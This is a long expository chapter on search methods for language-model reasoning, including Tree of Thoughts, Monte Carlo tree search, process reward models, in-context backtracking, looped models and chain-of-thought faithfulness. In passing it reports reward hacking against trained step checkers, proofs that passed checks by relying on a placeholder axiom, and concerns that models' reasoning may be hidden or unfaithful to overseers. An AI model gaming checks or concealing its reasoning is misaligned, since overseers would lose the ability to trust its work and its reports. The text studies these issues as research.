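Checking reasoning before it is finished can greatly reduce how much the network has to write. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the network gets each step right half the time. Only about one complete attempt in 1,000 is right, so finding a correct one means writing roughly 10,000 steps. If a perfect checker examined each step immediately, and the network rewrote any step that failed, the solution would take about 20 steps. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) cites earlier work that showed an exponential reduction of this kind for a tree search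 that prunes failed branches.

Real checkers make mistakes, however, and checking at every step gives them more chances to do so. If only one line of reasoning works, and the checker wrongly drops it 5% of the time at each step, that line has about a 60% chance of surviving ten steps.

### Beam search

Beam search is the simplest method of this type. Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues (2025), in *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning*, used it with models that answer questions about images:

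1. The network writes several possible next steps for each partial chain.
2. A checker scores each of these steps.
3. The program combines each new score with the earlier scores on the same chain, ranks all the extended chains together and keeps a fixed number of them, called the beam width. It deletes the rest.
4. The process repeats until the chains reach an answer.

With a beam width of two, the program might begin the coat problem by keeping both basic openings, one that takes 25% off to get 60 and one that adds the percentages to get 35%. If the two best chains in the next round both continue from 60, the program drops the other opening. Plain beam search never returns to it, even if both surviving chains later go wrong.

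Ahmadpour and colleagues tried two kinds of score. One was the network's own probability for the text. For the other, a second model graded each step from "excellent" (1) down to "bad" (0), and the program added the logarithms of the grades, which is equivalent to multiplying the grades. A single "bad" would therefore put a chain at the bottom of the ranking permanently.

On MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about images, beam search did worse than both a single chain of thought and plain voting for all five models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, scored 81.5% with beam search and 84.8% with a single chain.

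### Making 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13

*Tree of Thoughts: Deliberate Problem Solving with Large Language Models* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known work on searching over a language model's reasoning. One of its tasks is the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24, using each number once. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24.

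A "thought" in this task is one line of arithmetic. The network generates several, each with the numbers that would remain. The program then uses a second prompt to have the network judge whether those numbers can still make 24, with "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" as the output. It does this three times for each state, turns the outputs into a score, and keeps the five states with the best scores.

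The table shows how the first two rounds might go if the program kept only two states. The ratings are illustrative.

| Round | Starting numbers | Proposed step | Numbers left | Rating | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 9, 10, 13 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | maybe | keeps |
| 1 | 4, 9, 10, 13 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | maybe | keeps |
| 1 | 4, 9, 10, 13 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | impossible | prunes |
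| 1 | 4, 9, 10, 13 | 9 × 10 = 90 | 4, 13, 90 | impossible | prunes |
| 2 | 4, 4, 10 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4, 6 | sure | keeps |
| 2 | 4, 4, 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8, 10 | impossible | prunes |
| 2 | 6, 9, 13 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 6 | sure | keeps |
| 2 | 6, 9, 13 | 13 − 6 = 7 | 7, 9 | impossible | prunes |

In the third round the network proposes 4 × 6 = 24 and then writes out the full solution, (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24. The program stores the lines of arithmetic on each surviving branch, but the network doesn't need them all to continue. *Generating Chain-of-Thoughts with a Pairwise-Comparison Approach* (2024) uses similar prompts for the same game, and its prompt for the next step contains only the remaining numbers. The earlier steps are included again when the network has to write the final formula. Instead of having the network rate each partial solution separately, the 2024 method asks it which of two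 is more likely to reach 24.

Every step in the table is correct arithmetic, including those the program prunes. The network rates a step by where it leads. It rejects 10, 13 and 13 after trying a few combinations and concluding that the numbers are too big, which is a reason for abandoning that branch.

Yao and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard games. A single chain of thought solved 4%, and voting over 100 chains solved 9%. Tree of Thoughts solved 45% when it kept one state per round and 74% when it kept five. About 60% of the ordinary chains had already failed after their first step, so replacing bad first steps probably accounted for much of the benefit.

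The 100 chains included at least one correct solution in 49% of games, so even perfect selection among them would have done worse than the tree search. The two methods generated similar amounts of text, about 5,500 tokens per game for the tree search and 6,700 for the 100 chains. GPT-4 is long obsolete. The game also suits tree search unusually well, because each state is short and the network can often recognise a hopeless one.

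### Going back to an earlier branch

The search in the Game of 24 is really a beam search, because it moves forward one round at a time and never returns to a state it has pruned. Yao and colleagues used backtracking for small crosswords, with five words across and five down. Their program follows the most promising branch first and has the network fill in one word at a time. After each word, the network checks whether each remaining clue can still be answered with the letters in place. If it rates any clue impossible, the program prunes that branch, returns to the previous state and tries another word.

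This search got 60% of the words right, compared with about 16% for a single chain of thought, and completed 4 of the 20 puzzles. Without backtracking, it got only 20% of the words right. Pruning sometimes removed the correct branch because GPT-4 mistook an unusual word for a misspelling, as it did with "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum". Without pruning, the search reached correct solutions to three puzzles that the full method failed to solve, but it did worse overall.

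### The appeal to Newell and Simon

Yao and colleagues present their method as a return to the early days of AI. Their epigraph comes from a 1959 paper by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, who treated problem solving as a search through a space of partial solutions, where each operation leads from one partial solution to another. The space is usually too big to explore fully, so the solver needs heuristics, or rules of thumb, to decide where to look. Newell, Shaw and Simon used this idea in a program called the General Problem Solver. It looked for a difference between the current state and the goal, then for an operation that would reduce that difference. Newell and Simon compared the program's behaviour with transcripts of people thinking aloud.

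The game of 24 fits this account well. The remaining numbers are the state, the arithmetic steps are the operations, and the language model's ratings are the heuristic. Yao and colleagues note that earlier search programs used heuristics that someone had programmed or trained, whereas theirs come from the model reasoning about each state in words.

But the fit doesn't establish that the method deliberates, because Newell and Simon's theory describes a structure that people and simple programs can share. Someone who thinks deliberation is just heuristic search will conclude that the method deliberates. Aristotle might be sympathetic too, since his deliberator also works towards a goal and gives up impossible lines. Boghossian would still ask whether anything in the system takes one thought to support another.

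The comparison with people is also incomplete. The researchers decided in advance that a step would be a line of arithmetic in one task and a word in the other, whereas a person with an unfamiliar problem often has to work out what the useful steps are. The solver in the 1959 epigraph also uses information from exploring to explore further, but in Tree of Thoughts a pruned branch contributes no information to what the network writes next.

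The word "deliberate" in the subtitle comes partly from psychology, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking ("System 1") from slow, deliberate thinking ("System 2"). Yao and colleagues liken ordinary token-by-token writing to System 1 and offer search as a version of System 2. "Deliberate" here means slow and controlled, and most of the philosophical accounts require more than that for deliberation.

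### Monte Carlo tree search

Beam search gives each surviving branch a similar amount of attention. Monte Carlo tree search instead decides, again and again, which branch deserves the next piece of work. It became famous through programs that play Go and chess. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each pass through the tree into four phases:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the root, the program follows the most attractive step at each point until it reaches the edge of the explored tree.
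2. **Expansion.** It adds new possible steps there.
3. **Evaluation.** A network estimates how promising the new position is. Older versions played on at random to the end and recorded the result, hence "Monte Carlo".
4. **Backup.** The program passes the estimate back up the path and updates the average value of every step that led there.

In the selection phase, many systems use a rule known as PUCT. As *Chess AI* (2021) sets it out for the chess program AlphaZero, the program in state $s$ chooses the step $a$ that maximises

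$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average of the value estimates passed back through that step so far. $P(s,a)$ is the prior, the probability that the network gave the step before any search. $N(s,a)$ is the visit count, the number of times the search has taken the step, and the sum under the square root is the total number of visits to all the steps available in that state. $c$ determines how much the program explores, and in AlphaZero it grows slowly as the search goes on.

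Suppose a program has made 16 passes through the example with 4, 9, 10 and 13, and $c$ is 1.

| First step | Prior | Visits | Value so far | Exploration term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 10 − 4 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| 4 + 9 | 0.5 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The network initially favoured 4 + 9, so the search tried it most often, but the results were bad. The next pass takes 13 − 9. If that pass ends in a position worth 0, the average value of 13 − 9 falls from 0.60 to 0.45 and its total to about 0.61. The total for 10 − 4 is then about 0.75, so the search tries 10 − 4 next. One bad result changes where the program directs the network's work, but the search can still return to 13 − 9.

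### Checkers for individual steps

All these methods need a checker to judge unfinished work. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained such a checker, known as a process reward model, on human judgements. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake in each solution. A neutral step might be technically valid but a poor suggestion. To find informative examples, the researchers mainly chose solutions that the current checker rated highly despite a wrong final answer.

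The trained checker estimates the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Three steps at 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2 give a score of 0.17, so one doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score. Attempt 4 at the coat problem should therefore score badly, because it begins by adding the percentages. The usual method, which trains a checker on final answers, would count attempt 4 as a success.

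On a subset of the MATH benchmark, selection with this checker solved 78.2% of problems. On recent science and mathematics exam questions, it picked a correct solution from 100 attempts 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a checker trained on final answers and 61.3% for voting. However, Lightman and colleagues used it only to choose among finished solutions and didn't test whether it could guide one still being written.

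Human labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common one, in which the network continues many times from a given step and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. If six out of eight do, the score is 0.75. This measures how often the network succeeds from that step, which can differ from whether the step is valid. A mistake that the network usually corrects will score well, and a valid but difficult approach may score badly.

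### DeepSeek's negative report

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that became widely known for its strong results. The paper on the model, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), includes a section on unsuccessful attempts that explains why neither step-level checkers nor Monte Carlo tree search helped much.

It gave three reasons why step-level checkers failed. A single step is hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. And a trained checker leads to reward hacking, in which the model learns to get high scores without reasoning well. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) criticizes trained step-level checkers on similar grounds and proposes replacing them with checks that a program can carry out exactly.

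For the tree search, DeepSeek had the model mark its reasoning steps with tags and used a separate value model to guide the search. It then trained both models on the answers the search found, and planned to repeat the cycle. A chess position has a few dozen legal moves, but the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each node. This limit could leave the model stuck with solutions that were only locally good. The value model was also hard to train, and because it guided every step, its weaknesses affected everything the model wrote.

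DeepSeek's report is about training. DeepSeek accepted that step-level checkers can help to rank finished responses or guide a search, and that Monte Carlo tree search can improve answers when a good value model already exists. It also warned readers not to conclude that these methods can't work. But DeepSeek succeeded with a much simpler method, which rewarded the model mainly for correct final answers. Without any tree search, one version's accuracy on the AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

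*DeepSearch* (2025) later returned to the idea, building Monte Carlo tree search into training. It cuts the reasoning into pieces of 256 tokens, which is a practical answer to DeepSeek's first objection because it avoids having to define a step, although a cut may fall in the middle of an argument. Longer pieces made the tree narrower and the search less likely to find a correct solution.

Tree search is now one of many options for ordinary reasoning in words. *Strategist* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes Tree of Thoughts among its 18 baselines. In the paper's system, GPT-6 writes the code for new outer loops, tests them on sample problems and saves them for reuse. On average, these loops matched the accuracy of the strongest baseline at 39% lower cost.

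### Why formal proof suits tree search

Tree search has done much better in formal mathematics, where DeepSeek's difficulties largely disappear. In the proof language Lean, the state is a precise list of what remains to be proved. A step is a tactic, a command that changes this list, for example by splitting "A and B" into two goals. Lean rejects any tactic that doesn't apply.

The most prominent example is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues describe in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a result that Nature Asia equates to a silver-medal score. *NanoProof* (2026), an open system that closely follows AlphaProof's search, has one component that proposes tactics and another that predicts how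 deep the rest of the proof will be. Unlike a chess program, which must commit to a move before its opponent replies, NanoProof doesn't commit to any step until it has a complete proof.

*REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) adapts the selection rule to proofs. The program needs only one tactic that works, but if that tactic creates two goals, it must prove both. The search therefore picks the tactic that seems to leave the least work, but when several goals all need proof, it picks the hardest. The network has only 1.7 billion parameters. The table compares it with systems that write whole proofs on miniF2F, a set of 244 competition-style problems. Each system had 32 tries per problem.

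| System | Parameters | Method | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper-1 | 1.7 billion | Tree search | 79.9% |
| Kimina-Prover-RL | 1.7 billion | Whole proofs | 76.6% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 7 billion | Whole proofs | 75.6% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 8 billion | Whole proofs | 84.6% |
| Pythagoras-Prover | 4 billion | Whole proofs | 86.1% |

The comparison is uneven because one try for Reaper-1 is an entire search with up to 8,192 passes through the tree. Training also led later versions to make fewer search decisions but do more in each tactic, so part of the work moved from the search loop into the steps that the network wrote.

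The strongest provers of 2026 often don't search a tree of single steps. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that the leading systems on one set of tests write whole proofs and repair them using Lean's error messages. Numina-Lean-Agent, a general coding agent with access to Lean, solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition. Tree search remains a strong method for formal proof. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Harmonic's Aristotle, which uses Monte Carlo tree search, reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad.

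Even here, the checker can miss gaps. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) found proofs that compiled and passed a routine scan for gaps but depended on an axiom that Lean uses as a placeholder for missing proofs. In the larger of two tests, a full audit removed 19 such proofs from the tree search's results and 8 from those of ordinary sampling. The paper doesn't attribute the difference to the search.

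### How close this comes to deliberation

Among the methods where an outer loop selects, tree search has the best claim to be deliberation. It compares alternatives while the question is still open, and each evaluation affects what the network works on next. In Monte Carlo tree search, a bad result deep in one branch lowers the value of the steps that led to it, and the program turns to another branch. This resembles Shepherd's deliberator, whose attention moves over the options and the reasons for them until one seems good enough. Shepherd wasn't writing about software, but that part of his description doesn't require the options to be held in one continuous stream of thought.

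As with complete attempts, whether the selection responds to reasons depends on the checker. When the network rejects 10, 13 and 13 because the numbers are too big, its rating is based on a relevant consideration. *IneqAgent* (2026) searches over intermediate results in proofs of inequalities. Part of its score comes from a language model that compares the goals before and after a step and estimates whether the new state is simpler and closer to a complete proof. A score based only on the probability of the text need not reflect any such consideration.

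The main objection is that the network usually extends a branch without access to the reasons the program dropped the others, because its input leaves those branches out. Suppose the network has just worked out that one set of numbers is too big to make 24. When the program moves to another set, that finding isn't in the network's input, so the network may propose a step that fails for the same reason. The program keeps only a low score for the first set, which affects which branch it explores next but not how the network reasons about that branch.

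*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* describes a system that deliberately withholds error messages from its network. When an attempted proof fails, Lean produces a message that may identify the mistake. The system converts Lean's verdict into a number for the tree but doesn't show the network the message, because long messages would fill up its prompt. Training doesn't necessarily provide this information either. Wang, Ren and colleagues train their network on the successful paths through the tree, so it learns which tactics worked but not why the others failed. Cai and colleagues observe more generally that recovery often turns into repeated retries without principled revision.

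A defender can reply that the objection considers only part of the system, and that the system as a whole uses the results of every branch. It does use the scores, but the reasons behind them are either gone or in a record that nothing reads again. The system can therefore avoid a failed branch but can't apply what the failure showed.

Some provers do pass on the reasons an attempt failed. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), APOLLO uses Lean's error messages to locate the failing part of a proof, then repairs that part. The system in *h1* (2026) carries lessons from unproductive attempts into the next round, and the paper reports that this helps it make progress when it has more computing time. These systems have a much better claim to carry-over than plain tree search. A network that can read about its failures can also decide what to try next,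 which leaves less of the selection to the outer loop.

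## Search carried out inside a single line of reasoning

Current reasoning models can drop a bad idea without an outer loop choosing for them. Such a model writes one long chain of thought in which it tries something, checks it, finds a problem and goes back to an earlier point. The surrounding program only samples tokens until the chain ends. Researchers call this in-context search because the whole search takes place in the text that the network receives as input.

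Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, gives the example of finding two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21. The model first tries 5 and 5, but their product is 25. It then tries 3 and 7, which meet both conditions. The rejected pair stays in the text with the reason it failed, so the network can use both when it writes the next pair. A plain tree search would have left them out of the network's input.

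### How training produces backtracking

According to OpenAI, its reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. In outline, the training works like this:

1. The model writes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check.
2. The program rewards the attempts that end in a right answer.
3. It adjusts the network's weights so that the text of the rewarded attempts becomes more probable and the text of the others less so.

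If attempts that include some checking succeed more often, checking becomes more common, even though nobody rewards it directly. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI, where he is chief scientist, has tried not to supervise the reasoning process itself. He argues that without such supervision, there is no direct incentive to hide anything in the reasoning.

A program still selects among attempts, much as in best-of-n, but during training. By the time a user asks a question, that selection has shaped the weights, and the model can search within a single chain of reasoning.

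*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* compared reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B with ordinary instruction-following models. The reasoning models' chains read much more like a conversation, with questions and answers, changes of perspective and attempts to reconcile conflicting views. In controlled experiments, models rewarded only for accuracy began to write more in this way, and models first trained on conversational text improved faster. "Society" is a metaphor, since one network writes all the voices, but each voice can respond to the earlier ones, which separate attempts in a vote can't do.

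### When failed attempts help

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* sets out a mathematical theory of when a chain that keeps its failures beats independent attempts. In the theory, a solution is a series of $n$ steps. After each failed attempt, the network reflects and marks one step as the mistake. Each mark makes that step less probable the next time the network is at the same point. If $\ell_0$ is the original score of a step and the network has marked it $k$ times, the new score is

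$$\ell = \ell_0 - \eta k$$

where $\eta$ measures how strongly the network responds to its own criticism. Each mark multiplies the step's probability, relative to the alternatives, by $e^{-\eta}$.

Suppose a network begins the coat problem by adding the percentages 60% of the time and by taking off the first discount 40% of the time. If $\eta = \log 2$, each mark halves the weight of the bad opening. The good opening's probability, which would stay at 40% in independent attempts, rises to 57% after one mark, 73% after two and 84% after three.

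The main theorem covers the case where reflection is good at finding the earliest mistake. Let $W$ be the largest number of possible next steps at any point, and $\gamma$ the lowest probability the network gives to continuing correctly from a correct start. Let $p$ be the chance that reflection identifies the earliest mistake once the network has made that mistake $m$ times. Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the network finds a solution within

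$$T = \tilde{O}\left(nWm + \frac{nW}{p\eta}\log\frac{1}{\gamma} + \frac{1}{p^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

attempts, where $\tilde{O}$ means that the formula leaves out constants and some logarithmic factors. If the quality of reflection is fixed, the number of attempts grows roughly in proportion to the length of the solution. With independent attempts it can grow exponentially.

Finding the earliest mistake matters so much because it rules out every solution that continues from that mistake, whereas ruling out one complete attempt removes only one of an enormous number of wrong solutions. If reflection catches only mistakes in the second half of a chain, the theory predicts that the first step won't improve for a very long time. In a 30-step solution, the chance of getting the first step right could be unchanged after more than 32,000 failures.

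In this theory, encouragement is riskier than criticism because the chance of success falls if reflection raises the score of a wrong step. This fits the rewriting experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which criticism helped and praise alone made almost no difference.

The theory also suggests why reinforcement learning might produce such behaviour. In a simplified version of training, where the model learns to add one more attempt at a time, the same rule makes the best use of unreliable reflection, with $\eta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If reflection is right two-thirds of the time, $\eta$ is $\log 2$, as in the coat example. Real training doesn't proceed in such neat stages, so this is only a possible explanation.

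Experiments with small models support parts of the theory. Researchers put one error into a chain of arithmetic or algebra and had a 4-billion-parameter model look for it. The model identified the exact step in a fair share of cases, and long delays were uncommon. In another test, they cut a reasoning model's chains on competition problems at intervals of about 1,000 tokens and measured how often the model reached the right answer from each point. This rate generally rose, with some reversals, in chains that succeeded, while in failed chains it stayed low and fluctuated.

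The theory assumes that the network never resumes from a step it has already rejected. Real models do return to rejected steps, and the paper reports that these loops account for many of the failed chains. When a failed step stays in the text, the network can use it to avoid repeating the mistake, but it may not do so.

### Second thoughts at equal cost

Reconsidering an answer uses tokens that could have been used for more attempts and a vote. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) compared methods of reconsidering with a plain vote that generated the same number of tokens, counting every token a method generated, including its criticisms. The experiment used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and 150 questions from each of GSM8K and MATH-500.

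Three of the methods made the model assess or rewrite its own work. In Self-Refine, the model wrote an answer, then criticized and rewrote it three times. In Reflexion, it tried again only if it judged its answer incorrect, so Mirzaei also ran a version that always made three more tries. In self-judged best-of-n, it wrote eight solutions and picked the one it considered most likely to be right. The table shows each method's accuracy relative to the equal-cost vote, in percentage points.

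| Model and test | Self-Refine | Forced Reflexion | Self-judged best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | −6.3 | −5.0 | −7.7 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | −6.3 | −9.0 | −8.1 |
| 3B, GSM8K | −4.7 | −5.3 | −4.9 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | −5.1 | −4.2 | −14.1 |
| 7B, GSM8K | −3.6 | −5.5 | −2.6 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | −6.3 | −10.1 | −2.4 |

All 18 differences favour voting. The study made 36 comparisons in total, including some with planning and with debate between copies of a model, and no method reliably beat voting. In ten comparisons the other method did reliably worse, but only two of those results hold under a stricter correction for the number of comparisons.

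On GSM8K, Self-Refine with the smallest model scored 72.0%, the same as a single chain of thought, while generating about six times as many tokens. A vote using the same number of tokens as Self-Refine scored 78.3%. Beating a single chain therefore isn't enough to show that self-criticism is worth the extra tokens.

Mirzaei also compared the model's choice with a majority vote over the same eight solutions. Voting was better by 5 to 17 points with the two smaller models, but by only 1 to 2 points with the 7B model, a difference that may be due to chance. The gap narrowed mostly because the 7B model usually picked the majority answer. In the few cases where it picked a different answer and exactly one of the two was right, the majority answer was right more often.

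With the original version of Reflexion, the smallest model judged its first answer correct on all 300 questions, so it never tried again. The method looked efficient only because it had become a single chain of thought. Under the theory of in-context search, reflection that never finds a mistake can't improve the next attempt.

The MATH-500 results are less certain because each output was limited to 1,024 tokens. The limit cut off some long solutions, which hurt methods that depend on one final solution more than it hurt voting. Mirzaei repeated the 7B comparison on the 109 questions where no output was cut off, which were also the easier ones. There, the model's own choice beat a vote using the same amount of compute by 2.7 points, and Self-Refine's deficit shrank to 4.5 points and was no longer statistically significant.

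These results come from models that were prompted to revise their answers to mathematics problems with one right answer. Models trained to revise may do better. Mirzaei cites research in which a model trained to check solutions beat voting at about the 7B scale, and suggests that the training makes the checking worthwhile. DeepSeek-R1's improvement on AIME also shows how much reinforcement learning can improve a single chain, though that result doesn't include a comparison with voting at equal compute.

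Wen, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ParaThinker*, did make such a comparison, using a small reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. On AIME 2024, lengthening a single chain soon stopped helping, and voting with the same total number of tokens did better. So voting can have an advantage even in models with this training. However, both studies used small models, and neither shows whether the result holds for the strongest models of 2026.

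### Separate paths, one answer

Wen and colleagues argue that a single chain of reasoning is weak because the model struggles to recover from a flawed opening, a problem they call tunnel vision. They took reasoning that had led the model to a wrong answer, kept the first 100 to 1,600 tokens, and had the model continue from there. The longer the flawed opening, the less often the model reached the right answer, even when it had plenty of tokens left to reconsider.

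Their system, ParaThinker, trains one network to write several separate paths and then combine them:

1. Special marker tokens start the paths and encourage them to differ.
2. The network writes the paths at the same time. While it writes one, it has no access to the others.
3. The network then writes a final answer with access to all the paths. Learned labels let it distinguish which path each token came from.

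ParaThinker's training examples contained several solutions to each problem, written by a stronger model. With eight paths, its average accuracy was 12.3% higher than a single chain's for the 1.5B model and 7.5% higher for the 7B model. Its advantage over voting was smaller, at 4.3% and 2.0%. Because the paths run in parallel, answering took only about 7% longer.

One path can't use ideas from another, but the final answer can combine ideas from several of them. This is closer than best-of-n to what Dennett's Jones does when she brings her considerations together before choosing a job. The scores don't show whether the network combines arguments or mostly follows the majority of the paths.

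ThinkMerge, a method from Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Think in Parallel, Answer as One*, needs no training. The network first completes $K$ separate chains of thought. It then writes one shared answer. For each token of that answer, the program runs the network on every chain and averages the scores:

$$\bar{z}_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_i^{(k)}$$

Here $z_i^{(k)}$ is the score of token $i$ after chain $k$. The program turns the averages into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to all the chains and repeats.

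Averaging the scores can produce a different result from a vote. Suppose the next token must be 54 or 52. After each of two chains, the network gives 54 a probability of 60%. After a third, it gives 52 a probability of 95%. A vote would return 54 by two to one, but averaging the scores gives 52 a probability of about 67%, because the network's preference is much stronger after the third chain. Whether this is better or worse than the vote depends on whether the third chain is right.

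Averaging also works for computer programs, where two good answers rarely match word for word. On hard problems from the LiveCodeBench coding benchmark, ThinkMerge improved the success rate of two models by about 8%. But each run of the network processes only one chain, so it can't use one chain's argument to correct another's. The chains are connected only through the averaged scores and the answer they share.

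### Backtracking without words

A network can also change its answer before it writes anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studies a 3.5-billion-parameter model called Huginn. An ordinary network passes data through its stack of layers once for each new token. Huginn passes data through a group of four layers repeatedly, a design called recurrent depth or looping. Because developers trained Huginn with varying numbers of repetitions, Cui and Ye could stop it after any pass and read the answer it would have given.

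They tested it on 260 four-option questions, letting it run for 30 passes. One question was what kind of animal a starfish is, given that it isn't a fish. The probability was spread over all the options at first, then moved towards "fish", and finally to the right answer, "echinoderm".

Cui and Ye counted a change as backtracking if one option led for at least three passes in a row, and a different option later led for at least three and became the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases. In 72% of those, the abandoned option was the wrong answer most similar in meaning to the question, so the changes weren't random. When all the wrong options were plausible, the probabilities took 54% more passes to settle than when the wrong options were obviously unrelated. When no option was right, the network never settled.

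Backtracking led to the right answer only 52% of the time. Cases with backtracking were 34% more accurate than cases without it, but the questions may have differed in other ways. Proving that the backtracking itself helped would require preventing it and measuring the effect on accuracy.

Looping became controversial in September 2026. According to Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in part of GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) notes that OpenAI disputes reports that a new technique may have made the model's thoughts less transparent. Pachocki responded that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka points out that this neither confirms nor rules out looping, since a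 network could have twice as many ordinary layers, but he thinks it highly likely that Astra uses some form of looping.

Looping adds computation before each token, but a looped model can still write a chain of thought, as Astra does. In *An Alien Mind*, published a few days after the first reports, Pachocki doesn't discuss recurrent depth, but he writes that OpenAI's models are becoming much smarter even without putting their reasoning into words. He attributes this to better pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Models with or without loops may therefore be doing more of their reasoning outside the written chain.

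### Does the written reasoning do the work?

When a chain of thought contains a mistake, a doubt and a correction, the doubt may not have caused the correction. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* collects evidence that this causal link can't be taken for granted. In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University found that replacing a model's correct reasoning traces with wrong or irrelevant ones didn't make it worse at a formal reasoning task. A model trained only on correct traces still sometimes wrote invalid ones before giving right answers. In a 2024 experiment at New York University, even strings of dots could work in place of readable reasoning.

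Another team studied open reasoning models on mathematics problems and found that 30% to 60% of the written steps had very little effect on the answer. Removing half the steps hardly lowered accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) gives an example in which a model mostly answered "no" to each of two related questions, but its reasoning used different standards to justify the same answer. We would expect this if the model already leaned towards "no" and its reasoning followed that leaning, but it doesn't prove that this happened.

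Kambhampati compares the written chain to someone mumbling to jog their memory. He hypothesizes that the words put the network in a state that makes a good answer more likely, without necessarily describing any reasoning. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta that he doubts reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to write faithful chains. His doubt is compatible with Pachocki's point about hiding, because a model rewarded only for its answers may have no incentive either to conceal its reasoning or to report it accurately.

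Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed some of the best-known negative results, from researchers at Apple, as the product of a training quirk that models since GPT-5.5 no longer have. The researchers Quanta interviewed also accepted that findings from smaller open models may not apply to the latest products. Outsiders can't easily check, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their reasoning models' raw chains of thought.

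Written text can affect an answer. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the same model did worse when it had to continue from a longer flawed opening. But the experiment with dots shows that meaningless text can also help, perhaps because each extra token gives the network more computation. To find out whether a written doubt matters, researchers would have to remove or edit it and see whether the model still changed its approach.

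*When Does In-Context Search Help?* comes fairly close to such a test. It measured a small reasoning model's chance of success before and after points where the model corrected itself. Most corrections changed that chance only slightly, some lowered it, and a few raised it substantially. So a sentence such as "that can't be right" may mark a large change in the chance of success or almost none. Cui and Ye suggest another possibility, that an unfaithful chain is an incomplete account of a search the network carries out internally.

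### The same search in code, text and activations

On the coat problem, a tree-search program can discard the opening that adds the percentages and return to 60. A reasoning model can write the same opening, then correct it in the next sentence by going back to 60 and applying the second discount to the reduced price. In a looped network, the probability of 52 could rise for several passes before 54 overtakes it, with no written trace. Each system proposes an option, rejects it and settles on another, but the tree-search program rejects it in code, the reasoning model in text and the looped network in activations (its temporary internal values).

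Developers can also move a search from an outer loop into a model's own reasoning. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* proves that a model trained to imitate records of an efficient search closely enough will succeed almost as often as the original search. A developer could therefore record an outer loop's search, including its scores and its reasons for going back, and train a network to write the whole record. If the network then considered the same options and rejected them on the same grounds, it would be odd to say that the selection had become deliberation just because it now took place inside the network's reasoning.

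Even an ordinary chain of thought depends on code outside the network to sample each token and add it to the text. If relying on outside code ruled out deliberation, no language model could deliberate in writing. A process can also take place inside a thinker without being part of its deliberation. Boghossian, for example, doesn't count the visual system's computations as a person's inferences, even though they happen inside that person.

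So someone who counts a long chain of thought as deliberation, but not an outer loop's selection, needs a difference other than location. One candidate is carry-over, meaning that later steps in a chain can use the reasons an earlier idea failed. But an outer loop can pass on those reasons too, as some theorem provers do. The other main candidate is ownership, on the grounds that the loop's standards belong to whoever wrote the program or trained the checker. Reinforcement learning complicates that argument, because the standards a model applies within its own chain also come partly from a checker that its developers chose.

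## Whose choice the selection is

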